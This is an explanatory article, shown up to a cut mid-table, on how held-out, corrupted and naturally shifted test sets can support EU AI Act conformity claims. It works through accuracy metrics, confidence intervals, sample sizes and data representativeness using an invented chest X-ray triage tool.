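# Held-out and distribution-shifted test sets as evidence for AI conformity assessment in the EU

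## What the AI Act requires and what a test set can show

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before a company may sell such a system in the EU, it has to show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its job. Much of the evidence comes from tests on data that played no part in building the system. The basic test uses a held-out test set, which developers keep out of training and tuning so that they can estimate how the finished system performs. Harder tests measure performance under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in a test or in use. For these, developers add noise or blur to the test data, or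 collect new data at other places and times.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who assesses them

An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical study of the Act's accuracy rule, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) mention MRI scanners in this second category and think a melanoma detector would probably qualify too.

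A hypothetical tool of this kind analyses chest X-rays and flags those that seem to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. As a medical device, it would very likely be high-risk under the product route.

The provider is mainly responsible for compliance. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. The hospital that uses the lung tool is a "deployer" and has separate, lighter duties. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider usually does this itself and documents the result. Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products before sale.

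*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out how products are assessed. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body, called a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards, the official technical standards that support EU law. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The invented lung tool would most likely go to a notified body.

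Under the same regulation, the Commission may limit how far Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply where a product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so a provider of medical AI cannot yet be sure how much of Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, will apply directly.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to systems in regulated products. An EU amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). A system lawfully on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030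 in any case.

### What Article 15 demands

The whole article, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, takes a couple of minutes to read. Its first four paragraphs come to this:

1. High-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and must perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement, together with bodies such as metrology institutes. This is a duty on the Commission, and providers have nothing to do under it.
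3. The provider must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute. Systems that go on learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs.

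A fifth paragraph deals with deliberate attacks, which are a different problem and need different tests.

The article contains no metric, threshold or benchmark. A provider whose tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs cannot look up whether 90% is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product law normally fixes the required result in legislation and leaves the detail to technical standards. They doubt that the standards will settle which errors are tolerable. They expect procedural guidance on how to choose and justify a metric, with the decision about tolerable errors left to the provider and, eventually, to the enforcement authorities.

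"Accuracy" has a much broader meaning in the Act than in machine learning, where it is the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which describes accuracy as a system's capability to do the task it was designed for and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A provider can therefore satisfy Article 15 with a measure other than the share of correct predictions, and the lung tool's provider probably should.

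"Robustness" is even vaguer. Article 3, as amended in 2026, has 70 numbered definitions, but none for accuracy or robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide for companies that one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy a system showed in development, especially on inputs that were absent from the training and validation data but still belong to the system's domain. This is close to what statisticians call performance under distribution shift.

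The best support for this in Article 15 is probably paragraph 1, which requires performance to stay consistent throughout the lifecycle. Over a lifecycle of several years, hospitals do replace their X-ray machines. Paragraph 4 offers weaker support because it covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a hospital's new X-ray machine is not obviously any of these. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds "unexpected situations", which helps a little. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law, guidelines or adopted standards on what level of accuracy is appropriate, so providers have to justify the level they choose.

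### Training, validation and testing data

The Act is more precise about data, and the European Commission's text of Article 3 distinguishes three kinds. The 2026 amendment did not change these definitions.

- Training data serve to fit the system's "learnable parameters", the numbers inside a model that the training process adjusts.
- Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune everything else, such as the settings of the learning process, partly in order to prevent overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples instead of the general pattern).
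- Testing data serve to provide "an independent evaluation of the AI system", in order to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

Validation and testing data are both used to evaluate a system, but only the evaluation on testing data has to be independent. Article 3 lets developers take the validation set from the training set, but contains no such permission for testing data. The distinction matters because if developers try fifty versions of the lung tool and keep the one that scores best on the validation data, part of the winning score is luck that will not repeat on new patients.

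The definition does not say what the evaluation must be independent of. At the least, the test cases must have had no role in fitting the system, tuning it or choosing between versions. A stricter reader might also want different people to run the test, or want the data to come from different hospitals. Both are good practice in many settings, but the wording of the definition does not clearly require either.

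Medical researchers often use "external validation" to mean a trial of a finished model at another hospital. In the Act's terms, this is testing, and validation happens during development.

### Measures of performance

Suppose the provider of the invented lung tool has X-rays from three hospitals, taken between 2021 and 2024. It sets aside 2,000 of them at random, each from a different patient, and radiologists establish that 200 show a collapsed lung. The finished tool then produces these (invented) results:

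| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the image | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Tool does not flag it | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of all images that the tool gets right: (180 + 1,710) / 2,000, or 94.5%. Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine learning papers, is the share of true cases that it flags: 180 / 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 1,710 / 1,800, or 95%.

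Accuracy is the weakest of these measures for a rare condition. A tool that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on the same images, with a sensitivity of zero. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always reports "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though hardly anyone thinks they are.

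The fourth common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The lung tool gives every image a score, say from 0 to 1, and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 minus specificity on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

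AUROC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about a product that ships with one. If a new X-ray machine halved every score the lung tool produces, the images would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But if the tool flags images scoring above 0.5, it would now flag none, and its sensitivity would be zero.

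### What a random sample can support

Write x for an image, y for the true answer and f(x) for the tool's output. Let P be the population behind the test set, that is, the joint distribution of images and answers at the three hospitals in those years. The tool's true accuracy on that population is

A(P) = probability that f(x) = y, when (x, y) comes from P.

The provider can only estimate A(P), by drawing n cases from P at random and calculating the share the tool gets right. That share equals A(P) on average, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n). For the invented tool's accuracy of 94.5% on 2,000 images, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 93.5% to 95.5%. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 200 true cases, so its interval is much wider, about 86% to 94%.

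This result is strong because it assumes nothing about how the tool works. It applies equally to a neural network with a billion parameters and to a simple written rule. It assumes only that the test cases were drawn randomly and independently, that the radiologists' answers are correct, and that the tool was final before anyone saw its score.

The result applies only to P. A fourth hospital has its own distribution, Q, and the lung tool's accuracy there is A(Q). The standard error does not account for the gap between A(P) and A(Q). If the provider tests on 200,000 images from the original three hospitals instead of 2,000, the interval becomes ten times narrower, but it is still an interval for A(P), which may differ from A(Q). Bootstrapping, which computes intervals by resampling the test set many times, has the same limit because every resample consists of images from P.

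Better statistical methods cannot close the gap using data from P alone. A tool could in principle be right about every image in P and wrong about every image in Q, provided the two sets of images do not overlap. Such an extreme result is unlikely for chest X-rays, but that judgment relies on an assumption about how hospitals differ, which does not come from the held-out test.

Under the Act, testing data are used to confirm a system's expected performance. Article 3 defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and intended purpose as the provider's stated use, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Together, these definitions mean that the relevant population is the one the provider claims the system is for. If the provider offers the lung tool to every hospital in the EU, a random split of images from three of them measures performance on a narrower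 population than the definitions call for. Article 10, on data governance, supports this reading by requiring representative data.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

P and Q can differ in several ways, and it is important to know which one applies because some can be corrected by calculation and others need new data. Statisticians classify these differences by which part of the joint distribution changes. P(y | x) is the distribution of answers for a given image, and P(x | y) is the distribution of images for a given answer. The hospitals and figures below are part of the invented lung tool example.

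Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Formally, Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose a hospital buys a machine that produces darker images. A radiologist would still read each image the same way, and the tool's error rate on any particular image stays the same. However, dark images become more common, so overall accuracy falls if the tool is bad at reading them. The provider can estimate the new accuracy by weighting each test case by Q(x)/P(x), but only if the old test set includes some dark images.

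**Label shift** means that Q(y) ≠ P(y) while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). The condition becomes rarer or more common, but cases look the same. Suppose a collapsed lung shows up in 10% of X-rays at the original hospitals and in 2% at an outpatient clinic. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, since the first is measured only on cases and the second only on non-cases. Among 2,000 clinic patients there are 40 cases, of which the tool flags 36, and it also raises 98 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct therefore falls from two in three at the original hospitals (180 of 270) to about one in four at the clinic (36 of 134). Accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to 94.9%, but a tool that never flags anything would now be more accurate, at 98%. In practice, outpatients probably have smaller collapses that are harder to see, in which case Q(x | y) changes as well and sensitivity drops.

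**Concept shift** means that Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), so the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose a hospital starts to confirm diagnoses with CT scans, and its doctors begin to count small collapses that radiologists used to pass over. The X-rays are the same, but some of the old "no" answers are now "yes". This is the hardest of the four shifts to detect. The images need not change, so monitoring the inputs will not reveal it, and the provider needs fresh answers from doctors.

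In a **subpopulation shift**, the population is a mixture of groups g, so that P(x, y) = Σ P(g) · P(x, y | g), and only the shares P(g) change. Of the 200 cases in the lung tool's test set, 150 come from patients who stood for the X-ray and 50 from patients lying in bed. The tool flags 144 of the standing patients (96%) and 36 of the bedridden ones (72%), for the total of 180 in the table. An intensive care unit might have the opposite mix, with three bedridden cases for every standing one. Sensitivity there would be 0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 72% = 78%, even though sensitivity within each group is unchanged. A provider can calculate this in advance if it recorded each patient's position, but not from the 90% average alone.

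The categories overlap. A subpopulation shift is also a label shift if its groups are "case" and "non-case". Moving to a new hospital tends to bring several kinds of shift at once.

### Three kinds of test

Providers have three main ways to test a finished system on data that were not used to build it. A held-out test uses data that match the conditions of use, or at least the conditions in which the provider collected its data. A corruption test uses artificially altered inputs, for instance with added noise or blur, at set levels of severity. A natural shift test uses real data from places, times, devices or populations that were absent from the training data.

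A corruption test is easy to run and repeat, and it isolates one cause at a time, but it covers only the changes somebody thought to simulate. It also mostly tests covariate shift, since a little blur doesn't change the correct answer. A natural shift test can combine all four kinds of change, including changes nobody anticipated. But when the score falls, it is often hard to tell which change was responsible, and the result applies to the sites and years in the test and may not hold for new ones.

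| Kind of test | Question it answers | For the invented lung tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | How well does the finished system perform on new cases from the population behind the test set? | 2,000 random X-rays from the three original hospitals | Performance in any other population |
| Corrupted | How much performance does the system lose when a known disturbance reaches a known severity? | The same 2,000 X-rays with added noise or blur | Disturbances nobody simulated, and how often the simulated ones occur in use |
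| Naturally shifted | How well does the system perform at particular places, times or devices absent from the training data? | X-rays from a fourth hospital, or from a later year | Places and times outside the test, and often the cause of any drop |

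## Stating the claim, the pass mark and the number of cases needed

Before running any of these tests, the provider has to write down what the result is meant to prove. "The lung tool is robust" is too vague to test, and the official wording is not much help. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only international standard on AI robustness the EU had adopted by then describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. That is more than any X-ray tool could achieve or a finite test could show.

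### From intended purpose to claim

Tamponi and colleagues split the problem into two questions. "Robustness of what" concerns the performance that has to stay stable, such as the share of collapsed lungs the tool flags. "Robustness to what" concerns the changes the tool has to withstand, such as a new X-ray machine. The second question has no general answer, so a provider has to work it out from the use case, the type of data (images get blurred, text gets typos) and the model, since different models fail under different changes.

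They illustrate this with two published studies. In both, researchers used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in medical images and compared its AUROC before and after a change in the inputs. One team looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tried six kinds of deliberate attack on the model. The other trained its model to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on a US dataset.

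The tuberculosis study resembles what the lung tool's provider would do at a fourth hospital, but it has two gaps that a written claim should address. First, the Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the US labels covered features associated with the disease, and the US set also contained other lung abnormalities. A drop in the score could therefore come from the change in patients or from the change in what counts as a case. Second, the AUROC does not specify an alarm threshold.

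Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to find out what a robustness audit should cover. They define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated acceptance criteria. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) of a given severity. Passing that test does not show that the classifier can handle fog or blur, which need separate claims. They also want the scope to list assumptions, ways the system could fail and justified exclusions. Most of the practitioners surveyed agreed with the requirements, but nobody has yet tested them in real audits.

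Suppose the invented lung tool has this intended purpose: to sort adults' chest X-rays in hospitals, so that radiologists first see those that probably show a collapsed lung. The provider's basic claim then has these parts:

| Part of the claim | Invented lung tool |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0, including its image processing, flagging every image that scores above 0.5 |
| Population | Adults who have a frontal chest X-ray at the three original hospitals, standing or in bed |
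| What counts as a case | A collapsed lung of any size, as established by the radiologists who label the test set |
| Conditions | Images as the hospitals' machines produce them, with nothing added |
| Metric | Sensitivity, with one image per patient |
| Pass mark | 0.85, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed it |

The provider can turn this into a robustness claim by changing a row, for example by entering "images with added noise of a stated severity" under conditions or "a fourth hospital" under population. If the provider retrains the tool or moves the alarm threshold to 0.4, the old result is for a different system.

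The claim covers only three hospitals, so the provider must either narrow the intended purpose or add claims about other hospitals. The provider should also think about whether to leave out children, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, and a hospital that buys the tool will X-ray teenagers.

### What Article 9(8) requires

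Under paragraph 8 of the Act's article on risk management, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They should test during development as appropriate, and in any case before the system goes on the market or into service. These "thresholds" are pass marks, not the score of 0.5 at which the lung tool raises its alarm.

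The paragraph does not define "prior", but the most sensible reading is "before anyone sees the test results". Otherwise a provider whose tool scored 0.83 could then set the pass mark at 0.80. A document setting out the claim, dated and signed before the test, would be enough to show an assessor that the claim came first.

"Probabilistic" is harder to interpret, since the Act doesn't define the term. It may mean only that the pass mark is a rate, such as 85% of cases, or it may mean that the provider must also say how sure it is that the true rate reaches the mark. The lung tool's claim satisfies both readings. A provider that reports only the observed rate will fall short if the second reading is correct.

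Paragraph 5 of the same article links the pass mark to the rest of the risk file by requiring that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be judged acceptable. Missed cases and false alarms are different hazards, so there is good reason to give each its own pass mark.

### Choosing and combining metrics

Choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter, and Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to justify the choice in the technical documentation. The choice can easily mislead. For example, the news headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite gives the skin cancer app's accuracy in *ruling out* cancer as 99.8%. That sounds like negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are correct, which can be high even for a poor test when the disease is rare. In the invented set of 2,000 X-rays, the lung tool misses one collapsed lung in ten,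 yet 1,710 of its 1,730 all-clears (98.8%) are correct.

A false alarm about a mole leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma may go untreated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a factor U that expresses how much worse it is than the other. They note that this is ethically contested because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

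Providers can hardly avoid this weighing, though, because setting an alarm threshold implies a position on U, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a lower threshold would let the lung tool find 190 of the 200 cases instead of 180, but raise false alarms from 90 to 240. The provider would be accepting 150 more false alarms for ten fewer misses. The lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

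Some developers combine several metrics into one. The F-score, common in melanoma research, merges recall R (sensitivity) with precision P, the share of flags that are correct:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. The lung tool has a precision of 180/270, or 0.67, and a recall of 0.90, so its F-score is 0.77. A tool with the two values swapped would also score 0.77, but it would miss about 67 of the 200 collapsed lungs instead of 20. Raising β gives recall more weight. With β = 2, the lung tool scores 0.84 and the swapped one 0.70, but few people could say why β should be 2 and not 3. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly argue that because the effect of β is non-linear, even a developer who knows how much more recall should count will struggle to express it. An outside assessor has even less chance of working out the developer's priorities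 from the score.

Reporting the metrics separately is better for conformity assessment, although it means setting several pass marks. The lung tool needs at least two, because a tool that flagged every image would have perfect sensitivity. The provider adds a pass mark of 0.90 for specificity and requires the tool to meet both. This does not make it easier for a bad tool to pass, whereas accepting a pass on either one would. However, requiring both gives a good tool two chances to fail.

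AESIA recommends deriving the metric from the intended purpose and the risks the provider has identified, but its own example shows that this can be difficult. For a system that detects false complaints, AESIA identifies the risk of treating a genuine complaint as false, then selects the AUROC, which does not show how many genuine complaints the system would reject at its working threshold. Later in the guide, AESIA adds the confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer and so includes that number.

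### Where a pass mark can come from

No statistical method can decide how many missed cases are acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers, and that a statistical test then check whether the system meets it. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. Under the AI Act, however, the provider has to choose the acceptable probability, and how much standards will help is disputed. The provider can still have different people choose the pass mark and run the test.

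Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider human performance, existing practice and tolerable harm as starting points for a pass mark. These lead to very different pass marks for the lung tool. All figures in the comparison below are invented.

The pass mark could be based on human performance. Suppose radiologists on duty find 92% of collapsed lungs. The provider must decide whether the tool should match the average radiologist or the best one, and whether to compare them on sensitivity alone or on specificity too. If radiologists' readings define the right answers, a tool that spots a collapse they all missed is marked wrong, so a fair comparison needs a better reference, such as CT scans. The provider would then run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the tool is worse than the radiologists by no more than a margin fixed in advance. This would be the natural approach if the tool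 replaced radiologists, but it only sorts their queue, and they still read every image.

**Existing practice.** The hospital currently reads X-rays in order of arrival. A tool that found half the cases would improve on that, provided that radiologists did not start to skim the unflagged images, but a pass mark of half would be far too low to reassure anyone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that the required performance depends on the system's role. In their melanoma example, a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups has to outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to perform as well.

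**Tolerable harm.** A hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, and one in ten X-rays in the ordinary queue waits dangerously long. Without the tool, there are about 20 dangerous delays a year. The provider's clinical advisers decide they could justify three. If flagged images never wait too long and missed cases stay in the ordinary queue, a tool with sensitivity s leaves 200 × (1 − s) × 0.1 dangerous delays a year. Setting this equal to 3 gives s = 0.85.

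The third approach is the most convincing for this tool because a critic can see where the number came from and challenge it. The assumptions are open to challenge because false alarms lengthen the wait for everybody else, and the tool misses more cases among bedridden patients, who are probably sicker than average.

In *Governance-as-Code*, a proposal for automating compliance checks on generative AI, Paul and Nandy (2026) propose that providers declare and justify every such number and store it with the test result. They derive the pass mark for a robustness test from the system's documented baseline and a floor based on the state of the art. Without the floor, a tool that found 60% of cases on clean images could pass a rule of "lose no more than five points when the images are noisy" by finding 55% on noisy ones.

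### Allowing for chance

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the limit of 0.25. The example includes no margin of error. If the 0.18 were a failure rate based on 9 failures in 50 trials, a true rate of 0.30 would still be compatible with the data. This kind of decision needs confidence bounds, which the same paper lists among the main uses of statistics in a safety argument.

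For the lung tool, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity has to exceed 0.85. When cases are few, this is much stricter than requiring only that the measured sensitivity reach 0.85. A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.80, tested on 100 cases, has about a 13% chance of finding at least 85 of them by luck, but only about a 0.1% chance of its whole interval exceeding 0.85.

The provider uses the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Let p be the tool's true sensitivity and p̂ the share it finds among n test cases. The interval contains every value of p that satisfies

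|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. In other words, it keeps every true value from which the observed result is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose the tool finds 360 of 400 cases, so p̂ = 0.90. The top of the fraction is 0.9048 ± 0.0298 and the bottom is 1.0096, so the interval runs from 0.867 to 0.926 and the tool passes. If it finds 90 of 100 cases, p̂ is still 0.90, but the interval runs from 0.826 to 0.945 and the tool fails. The tool may still be good, but with only 100 cases the provider cannot rule out a true sensitivity below 0.85.

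A simpler interval takes p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using p̂ to calculate the standard error. It is unreliable when p̂ is near 1. For a tool that finds 20 of 20 cases, it runs from 1 to 1, which implies no uncertainty after only 20 patients. The Wilson interval for the same result starts at 0.839, so even a perfect score on 20 cases would fail.

### How many cases to collect

The provider can work out in advance how many cases the tool must find, and how likely a good tool is to manage it. The last column assumes a true sensitivity of 0.90:

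| Cases in the test set | Cases the tool must find | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 56% |
| 400 | 354 | 86% |
| 800 | 700 | 99% |

The tool found 180 of the 200 cases in the earlier test set of 2,000 X-rays, which would have been the minimum needed to pass. With only 200 cases, a tool that deserves to pass would do so about half the time, so the provider plans on 400 cases for the conformity test. A tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.85 would pass such a test less than 3% of the time.

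For other pass marks, a standard formula gives the approximate number of cases. Let p₀ be the pass mark, p₁ the sensitivity the provider expects, and w the value that sets the chance of passing (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). Then

n = [ ( z√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + w√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.90, a tool needs about 363 cases for an 80% chance of passing and about 471 for a 90% chance. The number of cases depends most on the gap between the expected result and the pass mark, because the formula squares that gap. For an 80% chance, a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.92 needs 176 cases, while one with a true sensitivity of 0.88 needs more than 1,050.

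The expected value of 0.90 usually comes from the validation data used to choose between versions of the system. The chosen version's score is partly luck, so a cautious provider will plan with a lower figure.

These numbers include only patients who have a collapsed lung. At the three hospitals, where one X-ray in ten shows a collapsed lung, finding 400 cases takes about 4,000 patients. At an outpatient clinic with a rate of 2%, it would take 20,000. Setting separate pass marks for groups of patients raises the total further.

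The provider should also fix the number of cases before testing starts. If it tests on 100 cases, falls short, and keeps adding cases until the interval clears the pass mark, a weak tool gets several chances to pass by luck. The interval on the final result doesn't adjust for the earlier attempts.

### Several images from one patient

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the tool's success on one doesn't change the probability of its success on another. Hospital data often violate this assumption. A patient with a collapsed lung may have four X-rays in a week, as doctors check whether the lung has re-expanded. The images show the same ribs and the same collapse, and may come from the same bedside machine. If the tool misses the collapse in the first image, it will probably miss it in some of the others.

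Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each patient contributes m images, and ρ is the correlation between the tool's results on two images of the same patient, then

effective number of cases = number of images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the provider's 400 positive images come from only 100 patients, with four images each, and the tool finds 360 of them. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of cases is 400/2.5, or 160. The Wilson interval is then 0.844 to 0.938, so the tool fails, although the same 360 out of 400 passed before. If ρ is 1, the result is equivalent to 90 out of 100 patients. An observed sensitivity of 0.90 needs at least 196 effective cases to pass, so with four images per patient ρ would have to be below about 0.35.

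AESIA tells providers to take dependence between data points into account when they choose a statistical test, but does not explain how to handle repeated images. The simplest solution is to use one image per patient, as the lung tool's claim does. The provider needs a rule for choosing that image, such as the first frontal X-ray that shows the collapse, because picking the clearest one would make the tool look better than it is. Alternatively, the provider can keep all the images and calculate the interval by bootstrapping, provided that it resamples whole patients and not single images. It could also count a patient as found if the tool flags any of the four images. That is a different claim and easier to meet, because the tool gets four attempts, and a patient would count as found even if their first X-ray went to the back of the queue.

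Patients from one hospital resemble each other too, since they share its machines and staff. This matters for a claim about hospitals in general, though not for a claim about the three original hospitals. Each hospital contributes so many cases that even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the effective number. With 400 cases spread evenly over three hospitals, a correlation of 0.01 within each hospital reduces it to about 172, too few for the tool to pass at 0.90. Three hospitals are also far too few to estimate that correlation reliably.

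## Gathering test data that match the conditions of use

Four hundred cases are enough to test the lung tool only if they match the conditions in which it will be used. If all 400 were tall young men X-rayed standing up on a new machine, the result would be statistically precise but of little use to an intensive care unit.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10(3), on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". That last qualifier most naturally covers errors and omissions, so a provider that collected data from the wrong patients can't rely on it, however hard it tried. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page omits both qualifiers and describes the requirement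 as data that are representative and free of errors. The summary is not binding, and hardly any real data set would meet that standard.

Paragraph 4 adds that data sets must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Neither paragraph explains these four words. For the lung tool, geography could reasonably mean the countries and their patients, and context the kind of department. Behaviour would include how readily doctors order an X-ray, which affects how many healthy people are in the queue. Function would include the machines and the software that passes images to the tool.

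*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides guiding questions for hiring software. One is whether the test data reflect the region of use, including its language and system of educational qualifications. Another is how the provider measured representativeness statistically, which Article 10 gives no method for.

Paragraph 3 allows several data sets to meet the requirements in combination, which helps a provider that adds bedridden patients from a second source to its test set. It would be a poor argument that bedridden patients in the training data make up for their absence from the test data, because the independent evaluation that Article 3 describes uses only the testing data. The wording of paragraph 3 doesn't clearly rule this out, however.

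A European standard on data may eventually settle some of these points. Davenport (2025), convenor of the responsible working group, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft had separate parts on raw data, labels and the use of data sets, including the independence of testing data.

### Mirroring the population or covering the conditions

"Representative" has at least two meanings, and they lead to different test sets. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts a sample that mimics the distribution of the target population with one that covers the range of possible inputs. In the first, each condition is as common as in real life, while the second contains enough examples of every condition that matters, however rare.

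At the lung tool's three hospitals, a quarter of patients with a collapsed lung are bedridden. A mirror sample of 400 cases would have about 300 standing and 100 bedridden patients, while a coverage sample might have 200 of each. Suppose the tool finds 96% of standing cases and 72% of bedridden ones, as in the earlier test. The 95% interval for the 72% runs from 63% to 80% with 100 bedridden cases, and from 65% to 78% with 200.

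The tool's raw sensitivity on the coverage sample is 84%, which would fail the pass mark of 85% although its real average at these hospitals is 90%. The provider therefore has to weight the two groups by their true shares (0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 72% = 90%). The weighted figure has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, against 1.5 for a simple random sample of 400 cases, so the coverage sample is slightly more precise in this example. It would be less precise than the random sample if the tool were equally good in both groups.

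Coverage looks like the better choice for the lung tool, but the provider needs the true shares either way. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

Aviation engineers check the two properties separately. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) follows objectives that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, plans to set. Its method compares the data on each operating parameter with the distribution engineers have prescribed for it. A second check tests whether the data cover pairwise combinations of the parameters.

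The second check is necessary because a test set can match the population on each variable separately and still misrepresent how the variables combine. A quarter of the lung tool's cases might be bedridden and a quarter over 75, exactly as in the hospitals, without one patient who is both. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with stratified sampling, in which developers split their data so that each part has the same proportions of, for example, men and women. When developers stratify on sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once, they need either a very large data set or a compromise, which often preserves each proportion but distorts the combinations. Checking the variables in pairs is more practical than checking every full combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 full combinations, far more than 400 cases can fill, but only 180 combinations of two.

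### Comparing test data with field data

To check how well a test set matches the conditions of use, the provider first describes the patients, the departments and machines involved, and how X-rays come to be ordered. It then lists every source of test data and the rules for including and excluding images. Exclusions deserve suspicion because they can make the test easier than hospital use. For example, a provider might drop blurred images because radiologists couldn't agree on them, but the system will still receive blurred images in the hospital.

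The next step needs field data, meaning a log of recent routine X-rays from the places of use. These images need no diagnosis, so they are cheap to collect. Suppose the provider logs 5,000 consecutive adult chest X-rays at its three hospitals in early 2026 (all figures invented):

| | Test set, 2021–2024 | Field log, 2026 | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient over 75 | 24% | 26% | 0.05 |
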